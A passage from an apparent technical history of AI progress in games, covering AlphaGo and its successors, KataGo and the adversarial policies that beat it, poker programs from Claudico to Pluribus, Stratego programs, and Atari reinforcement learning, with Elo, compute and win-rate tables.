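The rank histories do not show a clear jump in 2006. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Before 2000, the main evidence comes from the Ing challenges, in which the best program of the year played strong young players at a large handicap. The winning handicap fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change for three others. From 2009 to 2013, when all the top programs used Monte Carlo tree search, Zen, a leading program,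 gained close to one rank a year on the Go server KGS.

These data are too poor to rule out a jump of a stone or two. Programs rarely played in human tournaments before they joined Go servers, so many early ranks are educated guesses. Hardware also varied. Computer-go.info plots a 2014 event played on two-core laptops on the same graph as a 2015 match played on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. It also treats ranks from several national and online systems as equal and assumes that one stone means the same at every level.

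Even the long-run average is uncertain. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, beat two of three trainee professionals who each gave it 11 stones, which suggests a rank of about 6 kyu. By 2015 the best commercial programs had reached 6 dan on KGS. That is 11 ranks in 18 years, or about 0.6 a year.

A jump in 2006 might be hard to see because, by a rough calculation, it would have been only a little over one stone. If processor speed doubled every two years, machines became about eight times faster between 2000 and 2006. At 100 Elo points per doubling, the unused computing was worth about 300 points, and Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank, or one stone, with 230 points. The change of method mattered more for later progress, because from then on Go programs improved whenever computers did.

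### AlphaGo's two networks

By 2015 the best programs played as well as strong amateurs, but their playouts still often gave wrong evaluations of positions. AlphaGo, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network suggested moves, so the search could skip most of the 250 options. The value network estimated who would win, so the program didn't rely only on playouts.

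DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs on KGS. It predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions and adjusted it to win more often. This copy beat the original in over 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a free program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

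The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorized them, because successive positions differ by only one stone and all share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and used only one position from each, which changed the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. One evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts with the strong policy network, and used one fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

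During a game, AlphaGo's search selects the move with the highest total of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. To evaluate a position at the edge of the search tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. If the network estimates +0.4 on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win) and the playout ends in a loss, the position's value is (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3.

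Silver and colleagues removed these parts in different combinations and measured the effect, always on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors:

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
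| Policy network only, without search | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

Adding the policy network to the playouts-only version gained 959 points, adding the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so it is easier to divide credit between the two networks than between software and hardware in chess.

The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929 in the same tournament. It beat AlphaGo's playouts-only version because its playouts contained much more handwritten Go knowledge. The full single-machine AlphaGo was rated 961 points higher than Crazy Stone and won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a larger version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan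 Hui won two of five informal games played at faster speeds.

### What the cluster contributed

AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on its hardware. At two seconds per move, the same program ranged from 2181 to 3168:

| Graphics processors | Processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
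| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

Hardware alone thus made a difference of 987 points, slightly more than the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo on one machine.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, used these figures in early 2016 to argue that AlphaGo was a less sudden advance than it seemed. No Go program on record had used nearly as much computing, and on its smallest hardware configuration AlphaGo would have played only as well as a strong amateur. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people had written most rival programs. DeepMind had also collected a large set of human games. Brundage thought that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone meant comparing the best result from a huge budget with the best result from a small one. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the recorded trend, but saw no clear sign that it was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and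 hardware.

Brundage also pointed out that AlphaGo's rivals were already improving quickly with neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo's lead over the best programs when it was announced was therefore smaller than it appears from its published tournament.

Hardware explains only part of the jump. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was still rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors and had more time per move. More computing probably wouldn't have brought Crazy Stone level with the full single-machine version of AlphaGo. At 100 points per doubling, gaining 961 points would take nearly ten doublings, or about 800 times the computing, and more if later doublings added fewer points. AlphaGo's networks made it worth buying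 a cluster, which older programs couldn't have used nearly as well. The concern about human data became much weaker in 2017, when DeepMind trained a version without it.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its single network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses no playouts and evaluates each new position using only the network's estimate.

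Training works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and spends 40% of its effort on it, training pushes the network's probability toward 40%. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner toward the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better suggestions and estimates, so it plays even better and gives the network a new target.

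In mathematical terms, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π·ln p

where v is the predicted result and z the actual one, p is the network's probability for each move, π is the share of the search devoted to it, and the sum runs over all moves. DeepMind also penalized large weights, as Hoki had in Bonanza. The program searched 1,600 positions for each move of its training games. A new version of the network took over the production of games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best.

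After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It beat that version 100–0 after three days of training. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days.

| Program | Time of match or publication | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui 5–0) | October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3144 |
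| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol 4–1) | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |
| The same network without search | October 2017 | one evaluation per move | 3055 |

Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan had on 176 graphics processors. The original AlphaGo's policy network alone had a rating of 1517. Search during play still added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee can't be due to more computing during play, since the number of TPUs dropped from 48 to 4.

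Much of this rise came from a better network design. Silver and colleagues separated the effect of the design from that of self-play by training four designs on the same set of games. A residual network, a type borrowed from image recognition that lets signals skip layers, added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Removing human knowledge seems to have mattered less. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it was only 327 points weaker.

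These ratings are probably too high for the strongest versions. DeepMind's researchers warn that ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions would be unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play. But only DeepMind's own programs could challenge the two strongest versions.

AlphaGo Zero's rating climbed smoothly during training, just as the networks in Jones's Hex experiment improved smoothly with compute. Observers saw a jump because DeepMind did the training within a few weeks and published the result all at once.

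### Training budgets above the trend

DeepMind also used far more computing power for training than anyone had before. AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much training compute as any earlier AI system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as Master. The main training stages of the original AlphaGo took about four weeks on 50 graphics processors.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems. They found that a separate group of very large systems, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend, began with AlphaGo in late 2015. They attributed this group to the larger budgets of big companies. However, they chose its members by intuition and checked the choice statistically only afterwards.

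Some analysts saw AlphaGo Zero's compute as part of a steep but regular trend. In an OpenAI analysis that Carey (2018) discusses in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as the largest experiment of six years earlier, and the record doubled every 3.5 months. AlphaGo Zero was the largest system in that analysis, so the trend that made its compute look normal was partly based on AlphaGo Zero itself. The trend did not continue. At that rate, the record would have risen more than 400-fold by May 2020, when the language model GPT-3 appeared. According to an estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Other estimates put GPT-3 slightly below AlphaGo Zero, which would make the Go program the largest AI system by compute until August 2021.

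The later AlphaGo systems therefore departed from the trend in both method and training compute. The contributions of the two are hard to separate because no one had a reason to use that much compute to train a Go program until DeepMind had a method that could benefit from it.

### How many years ahead?

Paul Christiano, who offered the prize for the chess experiments, estimated the size of the jump in September 2021. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI might advance, in an online conversation that they and Cotra published.

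Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year and had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012. Almost four years later, AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat Fan Hui, was another four or five stones stronger, with about one stone due to more computing during play. This put it close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero then added around eight stones, and Christiano estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

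Yudkowsky questioned measuring progress in stones. He asked what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps, and suspected that someone had searched afterwards for a scale that made AlphaGo look predictable. The claim of an eight-stone gain also surprised him, since he thought even a perfect player might be unable to beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant the fixed number of Elo points between neighboring amateur ranks, and that his graph of past progress dated from before AlphaGo.

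AlphaGo's test results support Yudkowsky's suspicion of real handicap stones as a measure of progress. Four extra stones raised Pachi's Elo rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. Pachi was the weakest of the three programs and Crazy Stone the strongest, so a stone seems to be worth more Elo to better players. A graph in real stones would therefore make progress at the top look smaller than a graph in Elo does.

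Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the earlier pace of about 200 points a year. Only five years had passed, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano deducted at least two years for more computing during play and something more for inflated self-play ratings, which suggested a lead of seven to nine years. His final best guess was about ten. That would just qualify as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, and nothing in the Swedish chess list qualifies.

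The figure could easily be several years too low or too high. The 3,200 points match the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, but DeepMind's tournament used a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, not a 2012 one. If we count from 2015, only two years had passed, and AlphaGo Zero was about 14 years ahead before any deductions. The past rate matters even more. At Thompson and colleagues' long-run average of 84 points a year, the same gain would equal 38 years of progress. However, self-play may have inflated the 3,200 points by several hundred.

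Christiano deducted only for the computing used during play. He could not deduct for the enormous increase in training compute, because earlier Go programs had used so little that there was no trend to extend. The ten years therefore reflect both a new method and much more training compute.

### Cheaper training after AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, appeared two months later and used less training compute than the 40-day run of AlphaGo Zero. In Go it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero was as strong as the 40-day version.

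KataGo, a free program by David Wu, provides better evidence that training a strong Go program came to require less computing. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Facebook had trained ELF on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 processors of the same type, or 1.4 processor-years. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 50 in training.

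Wu removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in shorter training runs and measured how much longer the program then took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point on the board, and the final score | 1.65× |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Adding Go-specific information to the network's input | 1.55× |
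| Searching most moves briefly and only some in depth, to produce more games | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's next move as well | 1.30× |
| Trying unlikely moves more often, without teaching the network to copy the bad ones | 1.25× |

The first improvement trains the network to predict who will own each point as well as who will win. A win or loss reveals very little about what went wrong, but errors in the ownership predictions show which part of the board the network misjudged.

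The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that several of the improvements help more in longer runs, and attributes some of the remaining difference to how the two projects built their systems. The gain also depends on the baseline, since KataGo was only about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer reproduction of AlphaGo Zero. No single improvement accounts for more than a factor of 1.65, so KataGo's efficiency, much like Stockfish's strength, came from combining modest gains.

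Large training runs continued despite these savings. By 2022, KataGo's strongest network had taken over 15,000 processor-days to train, about 30 times as many as Wu's original run, and it could compete with top professionals without any search.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo can lose to some opponents despite its high rating. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo's specific mistakes. Each program learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. During its search, it could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's responses.

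The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against premature passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group.

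The second attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best humans. By the Elo formula, this score would put the attacker about 540 points above KataGo. Yet ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker, even though they lose to KataGo, so a single rating for each player can't represent all three results.

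More search didn't remove the weakness. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of the games. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs. The problem therefore probably lies in the training method these programs share. A program trained by self-play learns to handle positions that arise in games against itself, where these traps seldom appear.

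KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Wang and colleagues tested a network that had trained on them until May 2023, and a retrained attacker beat it too.

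## Equilibrium learning and move-time search in poker and Stratego

In poker and Stratego, unlike in chess and Go, players hide their cards or pieces from each other. For a long time this kept programs from looking ahead the way chess engines do. A leading poker program lost clearly to top professionals in 2015. After researchers found sound ways to search during play, its successor beat top professionals by a wide margin in January 2017. In 2019 a program whose final training run cost about $144 beat professionals at the harder six-player game.

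### Why chess-style search fails

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show how a chess-style search can fail when a player's choice is hidden. Suppose the first player secretly writes down a choice, and the second player then picks each option at random a third of the time. A chess-style search by the first player would find that rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero. It might therefore play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper and win every game.

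In poker, unlike in chess, the value of a position depends on how often a player would have chosen to enter it, because opponents draw conclusions from each action. A player who bets only with the best possible hand reveals that hand, and everyone else folds. A poker program therefore has to work out how often to take each action with every hand it could be holding, not just the one it has.

The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, as long as the players alternate positions.

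Researchers measure a poker program's average winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind (mbb). The big blind is a compulsory bet, and in two-player games the other player posts half as much. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb on half the hands and 500 on the rest, or 750 on average. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb per hand sizable.

A strategy's exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent would win against it than against an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors at one dollar a game, always playing rock has an exploitability of one dollar, even though it breaks even against someone who plays at random. A poker program can likewise beat every opponent it plays and still be highly exploitable.

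### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs compute their strategies with some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It builds on a simple rule called regret matching. After each game, the program asks how much more it would have won with each other action and adds the answer to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses each action with probability

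p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is the action's regret, or zero if the regret is negative, and the sum runs over all actions.

Suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The program now plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. In the next game it plays scissors and loses to rock:

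| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from game 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Regret from game 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in game 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If two programs follow this rule against each other, their probabilities may keep shifting, but the average over all games approaches the equilibrium of one third each.

CFR applies the same rule at every decision point. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead to that point, assuming the player was trying to reach it. This assumption is the "counterfactual" in the method's name. In the worst case, exploitability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds of learning, so halving it can take four times as much computing.

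Better versions of CFR need less computing. In the original form, the first round of learning, when the program plays at random, has a weight of 1/T after T rounds. Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm used for part of their 2019 training, gives later rounds more weight and reduces this to 2/(T(T+1)). After 100 rounds, the first round counts for 0.02% of the total instead of 1%.

In 2008 a program called Polaris beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker in which all bets have a fixed size. In 2015 the University of Alberta's Cepheus used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, to essentially solve the full game, which has just under 10^14 decision points. Its strategy isn't exactly an equilibrium, but it is so close that even a perfect opponent would win almost nothing. Cepheus also used a large cluster of processors, so the result alone doesn't show how much the faster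 algorithm and the hardware each contributed.

### Scaling up the wrong thing

No-limit hold'em lets players bet almost any amount, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10^160. Programmers solved a smaller version instead. They allowed only a few bet sizes and sorted similar hands into buckets, and the program treated all hands in a bucket alike. This reduced the game to about 10^14 decision points, roughly the size of limit hold'em.

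Brown recalled in the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* that the yearly computer poker competition then became a contest of scale. With more computing, his group's programs grew from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000, and each year's program beat the last. In 2015 the group's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against top professionals and lost by 91 mbb per hand.

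Exploitability tests reported in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) revealed a bigger problem in several leading programs of this type. A fairly simple attack could win more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of them, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Years of wins over earlier versions had hidden these weaknesses, much as ordinary Go games hid the weaknesses in KataGo.

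Claudico had trained for months but took only about 10 milliseconds per decision, while its human opponents stopped to think about difficult hands. Its computers were idle for most of the match, but more time per decision wouldn't have helped, because it only looked up answers it had already computed.

### Re-solving the rest of the hand

To use that time, a program has to compute a better strategy for the rest of the hand while it is playing. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a coin game to show why this is difficult. Only Alice sees how a coin lands. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can let Bob guess how it landed, and she loses a dollar if he is right and wins one if he is wrong.

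Bob's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Alice then earns as much from his guesses as from selling, whichever way the coin landed. If the two selling prices are swapped, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing itself hasn't changed. So he can't find his best strategy by looking only at the part of the game he is in.

A program that re-solves part of a game can be exploited if it assumes that the opponent has played as expected so far. If Bob thinks Alice usually lets him guess when the coin is heads, he will always guess heads. Alice can then sell the coin whenever it is heads and let him guess only when it is tails, which earns her 75 cents a game on average. Safe re-solving prevents this by giving the opponent an extra option in the calculation: to take what she could have earned against the original strategy. The new strategy has to work against an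 opponent who would take that option whenever it paid better. Researchers had published a form of re-solving by 2014, originally to save memory.

Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in simplified versions of no-limit hold'em. They compared a program with few buckets, one with many, and the small one with the best form of re-solving added:

| Game | Increase in buckets | Exploitability, few buckets | Many buckets | Few buckets plus re-solving |
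|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 150× | 89 | 9 | 10 |
| Large flop hold'em | 150× | 284 | 41 | 49 |
| Turn hold'em | 100× | 685 | 346 | 113 |

Re-solving improved play nearly as much as a 150-fold increase in buckets in the two flop games, and far more than a 100-fold increase in turn hold'em.

Brown has often described the gain as much larger. On the podcast, he said that adding search was equivalent to making the model and its training 100,000 times bigger, and that he had made them only 100 times bigger in three years of doctoral work. In a TED talk (captioned on VoiceTube), he compared this increase to about 20 seconds of thinking per hand. In his slides for a Stanford lecture (Brown 2026, in *RL for LLMs*), he traces the comparison to the 2017 paper and "a medium-sized poker game".

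The results in the table cover increases of only 100- to 150-fold, so the figure of 100,000 seems to be an extrapolation. It is plausible for turn hold'em, where 100 times more buckets cut exploitability roughly in half. At that rate, matching re-solving would take about 180,000 times more buckets. But the trend can't continue quite that far, because with 276,000 times more buckets, each of the 55 million situations would have its own bucket and grouping would cause no errors. The estimate also concerns exploitability in a simplified game, not winnings against people in the full game.

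Even so, search replaces far more training in poker than in Hex, where Jones found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search. A poker program that re-solves can stop grouping hands in the current situation and can work out a reply to the exact bet its opponent made, instead of rounding the bet to a familiar size. Re-solving is therefore a new method rather than a longer run of the old calculation, although it needs more move-time compute to work.

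### Three programs against professionals

DeepStack, from a group led by the University of Alberta, re-solved the game at every decision. To avoid calculating to the end of the game, it looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of each hand a player might hold. The network needed both players' ranges as input, meaning the probability that they held each possible hand. The researchers trained it on about 11 million random situations that they had solved in advance. DeepStack took under five seconds per decision on a single graphics card.

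Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used a precomputed strategy early in each hand and re-solved the later part. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports Libratus's win over four specialists in the two-player game.

Pluribus, their next program, faced five opponents. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, and nobody has proved that CFR finds one. Searching to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, would also have taken too long. Pluribus stopped earlier and assumed that each player would then follow one of four strategies: the precomputed one, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. This search rates a lopsided plan poorly because an opponent can exploit it by switching strategies.

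| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result (mbb per hand) | Standard error | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 professionals | 80,000 | −91 | – | almost no computing |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 | under 25 | 1 graphics card |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 top specialists | 120,000 | +147 | about 40 | 100 processors |
| Pluribus, 2019, one copy | 5 at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | +48 | 25 | 2 processors |
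| Pluribus, 2019, five copies | 1 at a time, 2 in all | 10,000 | +32 | 15 | 2 processors |

The results for DeepStack and Pluribus include a correction for luck. It barely changed DeepStack's result, which was 492 without it.

DeepStack's margin is the largest, but its opponents were probably the weakest. Its researchers recruited people who described themselves as professional poker players, and these players lost almost two thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. The other, who did best, lost 70 mbb per hand, which could have been chance. Libratus offers better evidence that a program had surpassed the best humans, because it faced specialists who competed for $200,000 in prize money.

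Pluribus is the most informative case for separating the effects of method and computing. Computing its strategy in advance took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144. Brown said on the podcast that Claudico had trained for about two months on a thousand processors. That is about 1.4 million processor-hours, more than 100 times as many, yet Claudico lost at a simpler game. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus. More hardware can't explain this improvement, so most of it must have come from better methods. The $144 covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to the design.

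The evidence that Pluribus beat the professionals is weaker than the evidence that it was cheap. Its win rate of 48, with a standard error of 25, is just under two standard errors above zero. The second experiment also favors Pluribus, but only one of the two professionals in it, Darren Elias, lost by a statistically significant margin.

Nobody can say how many years of progress these programs represent, because the matches involved different opponents and two different games, and the yearly competition between programs ended in 2018. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), the competition's strict limits on computing no longer suited programs that search during play. Less than two years after Claudico's match against top professionals, its successor did about 238 mbb per hand better, but there is no earlier match of the same kind on record from which to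 estimate a trend.

### Language models at the poker table

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, has since built a stronger program that combines self-play training with real-time search. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands.

In March 2026 Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, tested general-purpose language models against it. Each model played 5,000 two-player hands with no tools and no special training. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 mbb per hand, plus or minus 30. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 308. GPT-4, released nearly three years before GPT-5.3, lost 1,362, about twice as much as a simple program that folded whenever it could.

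This is rapid progress for systems that weren't built for poker, and part of it probably comes from the reasoning training covered later. But more thinking didn't always produce measurably better results. Testing GPT-5.3 cost $288 at its second-highest reasoning setting and $1,041 at its highest, and the difference in results was well within the margin of error. Playing those 5,000 hands at the highest setting cost seven times as much as training Pluribus's strategy.

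Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. The models were also predictable. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit this habit. A perfect opponent would probably win a lot more than 160 mbb per hand.

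In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that special training made language models markedly better at poker, but that simply teaching them to imitate correct decisions had limits. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models played at an expert level without special training or a program that solves poker positions.

### Stratego with and without search

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. DeepStack's kind of search tracks every hand a player might hold, and it can't do the same for that many arrangements.

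DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, learned through self-play and used no search. In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepNash avoided this by penalizing strategies that strayed too far from a reference strategy. Once learning settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and the process started again, as Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes.

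DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place there. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), wrote in the paper that he had never seen a program come close to that level.

University researchers Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented its successor, Ataraxos, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos changed the training and added search. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large changes of strategy, then reduces both together. Before each move, a second network predicts several possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then plays each candidate move forward 40 moves under these predictions, compares the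 resulting positions, and makes one more training-style adjustment for the current decision only. This takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more than 600 weeks at number one. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, for a score of 85%. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

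Ataraxos's 85% and DeepNash's 84% can't be compared directly, because DeepNash earned its score against a range of strong players and still ranked third. Luck also limits how high any score can go. In the discussion of *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*, Paul Christiano guessed that a reasonably strong player might beat even a perfect one 10 to 20% of the time. The two programs haven't played each other, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

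Ataraxos's main training run took one week on 16 graphics processors and used about 1/500 as much computing as DeepNash's. Since DeepNash was weaker, the compute-equivalent gain in training is at least 500 by this measure. Ataraxos needed 1/100 as many training examples, so a factor of about 100 came from learning more from each example, and the remaining factor of 5 came from using less computing to process each one. Pluribus's new method had also achieved more with much less computing.

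It is less clear how much of Ataraxos's strength comes from search, because its training changed as well. Search works in other games with a lot of hidden information. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can reach, a search program called Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). But better self-play may be enough in some games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, an online strategy game, by plain self-play, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two best human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

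## Reinforcement learning in Atari, Dota 2, StarCraft and Pokémon

Unlike chess or Stratego, most video games keep a running score, so a program can learn from them without an opponent. Simulated games run fast, and a laboratory with enough computers can give a program decades of practice in a few days. Progress in video games has therefore come from better learning methods, more practice and more computing.

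### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives the image on the screen, presses a button and measures how the score changes. Many agents learn a value for each button, which is the total score they can expect if they press it now and play well afterwards. Later points count slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose an agent estimates that moving left is worth 90 points. It moves left, scores 10, and estimates that its best option in the new position is worth 100. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, the estimate for moving left should have been 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109, so training moves it from 90 toward 109. Over millions of steps, these corrections spread from a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it. The agent also sometimes presses buttons at random, because otherwise it might never try an option that it underrates.

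*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, applied this rule to games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Their agent, DQN, used a deep neural network and trained on random samples of its past experience. It chose joystick moves directly from raw pixels, with no handwritten description of the screen, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a major achievement. The deep network may have mattered less than it seemed. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues built some of the same assumptions about images into a simple linear formula and got scores competitive with DQN's.

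### Atari with millions of frames and with billions

Every Atari game counts points differently, so researchers convert the results to human-normalized scores:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the score of a professional games tester. If random play scores 200, the tester 1,200 and the agent 3,200, the agent gets 300%. Researchers usually summarize results as the median over 57 games, which they have reported since DeepMind's larger DQN study of 2015.

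| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Median score | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 79% | – |
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 200 million | 223% | – |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 434% | – |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 52 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | November 2019 | 200 million | 731% | – |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 2,041% | 51 |
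| Agent57 | March 2020 | 90 billion | 1,933% | 57 |
| Muesli | 2021 | 200 million | 1,077% | 52 |
| MEME | September 2022 | 1 billion | 1,185% | 57 |

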